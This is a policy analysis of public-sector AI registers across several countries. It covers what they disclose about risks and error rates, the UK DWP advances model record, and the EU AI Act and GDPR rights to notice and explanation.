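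The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022, US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and Canada released its first federal register in November 2025. The EU is planning a database of high-risk systems. The table separates fields that describe a design or plan from those that report on a system in use.

| Register | Design or plan | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| UK standard | Owner, purpose, human review, training, appeals, data, risks, impact assessments | Phase, scale of use, model performance |
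| Canada | Description, users, capabilities, data sources, developer, intended results | Status |
| Netherlands | Purpose, legal basis, human role, risks, impact assessments, data, technical functioning | Status |
| US | Purpose, data, risks, appeals | Status, external evaluation |
| Planned EU database | Intended purpose, data and operating logic, instructions for use, declaration of conformity, summaries of impact assessments | Status, including withdrawal or recall |

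A status field shows whether a system is running, but not how well it works. Canada's register also has a "results" field, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of all 409 entries, found that it mainly describes what departments hope to achieve. For example, the aim of a tool called ProteBee is "reducing the analysis processing time by at least 50%", which doesn't show whether the tool has saved any time.

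Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers to register most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU database before launch, and public bodies to register their use of them. Private deployers have no such duty, so a job applicant could look up a hiring tool in the database but not find out which companies use it. The information required by Annex VIII does not include error rates, complaints or incidents. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a non-public section of the database.

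Like the monitoring duty in Article 72, Article 49 formally applies already, but the rules that define stand-alone high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

According to Peljto and colleagues, a template developed by nine European cities in the Eurocities network requires a city to describe how it monitors performance, how staff can intervene and how people can object. But cities use the template voluntarily and answer in free text, so a city could describe its monitoring without giving any results.

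### One UK record on monitoring

Data in Government's blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the UK standard as "internationally renowned as best practice". The standard has more room for operating results than most, but departments decide how much to include. The table shows how DWP filled in the fields most relevant to monitoring in its record for the Universal Credit advances model.

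| Field | DWP's entry | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency and scale of usage | Withheld | How many people the model refers |
| Required training | "N/A" | How employees learn to review referrals |
| Appeals and review | Claimants can appeal payment decisions in the usual way | How many appeal, and how many win |
| Maintenance | Regular fairness assessments, and retraining if performance falls significantly | How often DWP checks, and what counts as significant |
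| Model version | Withheld | Whether DWP has replaced the model since its last assessment |
| Model performance | Around three times as effective as a control group | How many referrals and refusals are wrong |
| Risks and mitigations | "Minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment | Which risks DWP considered, and what it did about each |

DWP withheld 17 fields in all, citing section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement.

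The entry on risks repeats the entry on impact assessments. Both use two sentences from the July 2025 fairness assessment, in which DWP concluded that there were minimal concerns and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. In the next sentence, DWP announced the planned retraining, which the record doesn't mention. The record links to the assessment, but someone who read only the record wouldn't learn that DWP had found anything to correct.

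The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), shows how a department could do better. In its fictional example, a council uses software to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. The record includes the model's version. According to the record, the council will reconfigure the model if a fairness measure falls below 0.85, and it counts how often staff override the software and how many appeals succeed. This gives readers an indicator, a threshold and an action, but even this example omits the number of overrides and successful appeals.

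Before publication, a central team checks that each record is complete and easy to understand. The guidance says this check is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". The guidance also recommends that departments review their records every few months. DWP's page lists no update since its publication in December 2025.

### Blank fields and missing systems

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from 17 national and international instruments covering 72 countries. It matches the instruments' fields to 23 common concepts, such as the responsible organisation, the data used and human involvement. Every instrument has fields for the names of the system and the organisation. By the paper's count, only two have a field for risks (the Dutch and US ones), two for external evaluation (the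 French and US ones) and one for appeals (the US one).

These counts seem slightly too low, because DWP's record has fields for both risks and appeals. They may be based on summary data for the UK instead of the full records. Even with the UK added, only three of the 17 instruments would cover risks and two would cover appeals.

Some fields are often empty. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 concepts but was only 54.9% complete on average, the lowest figure in the study. Argentina's was 100% complete but covers only five concepts, so an average US record, with about 11 or 12 completed fields, still has more than twice as many as an Argentinian one. Completion rates also don't show whether the answers are informative, since a field that contains only "withheld" isn't blank.

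Registers can also omit systems. The UK's register had 133 records, and an EU-funded collection, Public Sector Tech Watch, had 135 for the UK. Das and Guha could confirm only six matches between the two lists. Differences in names and definitions may have hidden other matches, but the small overlap suggests that neither list is complete.

In Canada, 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register. Das and colleagues couldn't find an entry for Chinook, a tool immigration officials use to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. It might be listed under another name, but an applicant who had read about Chinook in the press still wouldn't find it.

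About 86% of the Canadian systems are for government employees, but these systems can still affect the public. For example, border officers use a name-matching tool called SSAName3, which draws on 28 banks of personal information and flags travellers as possible security risks. The register contains almost nothing about how officers check those flags. Das and colleagues argue that the register makes such systems look like reliable office tools when they are part of decisions that people may want to contest.

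They also found few completed impact assessments linked to the entries, although Canadian departments must publish them. A separate Canadian project they cite found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Some of those tools may not have needed an assessment, so the 4% isn't a compliance rate.

Germany has no mandatory federal register. Peljto and colleagues tested its two main public platforms against a checklist taken from a 2025 proposal for a national register. One platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, covers AI in public administration. In May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 others that were planned, in development or being retired. It has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. The other platform mainly promotes research and innovation and has no information about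 risks.

As outsiders, the researchers often couldn't tell how the platforms checked or updated their entries. Their checklist also counts every item equally, so a missing logo matters as much as a missing fundamental rights assessment. Their charts are therefore more useful for finding gaps than for ranking the platforms.

### What readers can do with an entry

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined what outsiders could learn from one entry in a Dutch city's register. The entry described Avola, software that applies written welfare rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Four city employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations took part in interviews or workshops. Six of the eight added missing people, procedures and questions to a map of the system.

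The entry showed that the city had carried out data protection and fundamental rights assessments, but it didn't include the findings. The civil society participants asked who had taken part in the assessments, when they took place and whether they covered the current version of Avola. An ombudsman's researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

City staff had shared the fundamental rights assessment itself with the researchers. It contained no evidence of rights violations, but it showed that the city didn't track error metrics. The city had answered the form's question about them by saying that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Nobody can know that errors are rare without counting them. The supplier may have had its own figures, but they weren't in the assessment.

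The researchers used the maps to work out how harm could occur. For example, a caseworker might accept a wrong recommendation based on outdated personal data. The city sends each complaint back to the caseworker responsible for the case, so the city might not notice when several complaints have the same cause. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the study covers one system and eight participants. But they show why "assessment completed: yes" is weak evidence that the system is safe.

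The same study also supports having registers. The entry gave outsiders a specific system to ask about and showed that assessments of it existed, so they could request the assessments under freedom of information law. An audit office can also use a register to choose which systems to examine. Registers may therefore be most useful to ombudsmen, journalists and researchers, who have the time and skills to follow up and can then help people who would never read a register themselves.

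Registers may be even more valuable inside government. Peljto and colleagues summarise research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that completing an entry made Dutch civil servants consider a system's legal basis, its justification and how they managed its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The oversight bodies and watchdogs in the same research found the published information of limited use, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

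According to the UK guidance, most teams need only three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. If a department takes weeks to find out who is responsible for a model or how it performs, preparing the record has revealed a problem worth knowing about.

### Exemptions and delays

The UK's exemptions follow freedom of information law, so a department may leave out whatever it could lawfully refuse to release if someone requested the full record. In rare cases it can keep a tool's existence secret. Under the policy, departments should usually give less detail rather than nothing, such as a broad description of the data instead of the exact sources.

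Some secrecy is justified, because if DWP published the characteristics that raise a claimant's score, fraudsters could change their applications to avoid them. The model's version number seems less likely to help fraudsters, and the number of people the model refers each year doesn't show how it chooses them.

Commercial secrecy is another common reason for withholding information. The policy warns departments not to apply this exemption too broadly and encourages them to make their expectations clear when inviting bids. Before signing a contract, for example, the benefits agency could require the supplier to allow publication of error rates.

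Sometimes an outsider can see secret material but can't share it, as with the classified evidence that DWP showed the IMA about its advances model. This is better than no outside check, but the public has to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

Departments can also be slow to publish. The UK made records mandatory in February 2024, but DWP published its first a year later. In January 2025, someone asked DWP for a list of the tools it planned to register. DWP refused because it intended to publish the information eventually, although it had no date for this. ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) ordered DWP to release the names within 30 days, partly because some of the tools were already in use. The record for the advances model appeared in December 2025, 22 months after the requirement began.

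The UK government had published just over 70 records of algorithmic tools by May 2025, according to *Working in the open*, part of its digital roadmap. Departments face limited pressure to publish. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) explains that departments seeking approval for certain higher-risk spending must say how they will meet the requirement. A department that answers "no" must give its reasons, but its request isn't automatically rejected.

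### What an affected person is told

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems to inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. An explanatory recital adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The article doesn't require the deployer to say how often the system is wrong.

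Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For claim 20417, a useful explanation would be: "Our software flagged your claim because payroll earnings of €1,280 exceeded the €640 you declared. An official accepted the payroll figure and stopped your payment."

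The claimant's right to an explanation is less clear if the official doesn't know that a model flagged the claim, as at DWP. An EU agency with the same arrangement might argue that the official based the decision on the evidence and not on the model's output. But the official would not have reviewed the claim without the flag, so the claimant has a good case for an explanation of both the flag and the decision. The duty to notify seems to apply either way, because it covers systems that assist in decisions.

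Article 26(11) takes effect in December 2027 for new systems. Article 86 formally applies already, but it too depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk. Public bodies that keep an older system unchanged may not have to comply with either article until August 2030.

The GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a significant decision about them. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

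Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The court suggested it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If software alone had stopped the payment in claim 20417, the agency could have said, "With payroll earnings of €640, the software would not have flagged your claim." The claimant would then know which figure to challenge.

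If changing either the earnings or the address would have prevented the flag, the agency could use this kind of explanation to mention only the earnings and hide a questionable use of addresses. An explanation of one person's case also cannot show whether the software treats groups differently.

The court also ruled that companies can't automatically refuse access by citing trade secrets. A company that wants to protect such information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in these cases.

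Australia takes a more general approach. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making such a decision. The policy must list the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decisions the program makes alone, and the kinds it contributes to.

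The words "computer program" cover simple calculations as well as AI, so the duty would cover a scheme like Robodebt. But the department could state in its policy that it used income data to calculate debts without mentioning that it assumed people earned the same amount every fortnight. The duty also doesn't require the department to notify each affected person, so people would have to find and read the policy themselves.

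### Whether operating results become public

None of the five registers has a compulsory field for live error rates, audit findings or incidents, although some of this information becomes public in other ways.

| Information | Where some of it appears | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Performance fields in UK records, and separate reports such as DWP's fairness assessment | Departments choose the measures and often leave out the share of wrong decisions |
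| Audit findings | New York City's bias audits, Canada's peer reviews, and reports by public audit offices | New York's audits compare selection rates, Canada's reviews precede launch, and audit offices examine few systems |
| Incidents | Press reports, court cases and public databases | The AI Act requires reports to authorities, but contains no general duty to publish them |

Most of what the public knows about how the Department for Work and Pensions' model treats different groups comes from its fairness assessments, one of which a charity obtained through a freedom of information request. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also published a letter from the department about the model's effectiveness assessment in September 2026, nearly eight weeks after the date on the letter.

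Das and Guha suggest a common core for all registers, including a system's status and the date of the last update, with additional modules on topics such as risk and evaluation. The benefits agency could use an evaluation module to publish its results every three months. An entry might read: "From January to March, model 4.2 raised 1,500 flags, of which 40% were correct. Officials stopped 720 payments. A second review of a random sample of 200 of these payments found that 25% should not have been stopped. In one incident, 59 people lost their benefit because payroll figures were doubled."

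This wouldn't help a fraudster avoid a flag, because it doesn't reveal the model's inputs or threshold. The case for withholding the model's recall is stronger. If the agency announced that the model caught only 17% of incorrect claims, more people might risk making a false claim. The agency could give the exact figure to auditors and Parliament in confidence, and still publish how often it wrongly stops people's payments.
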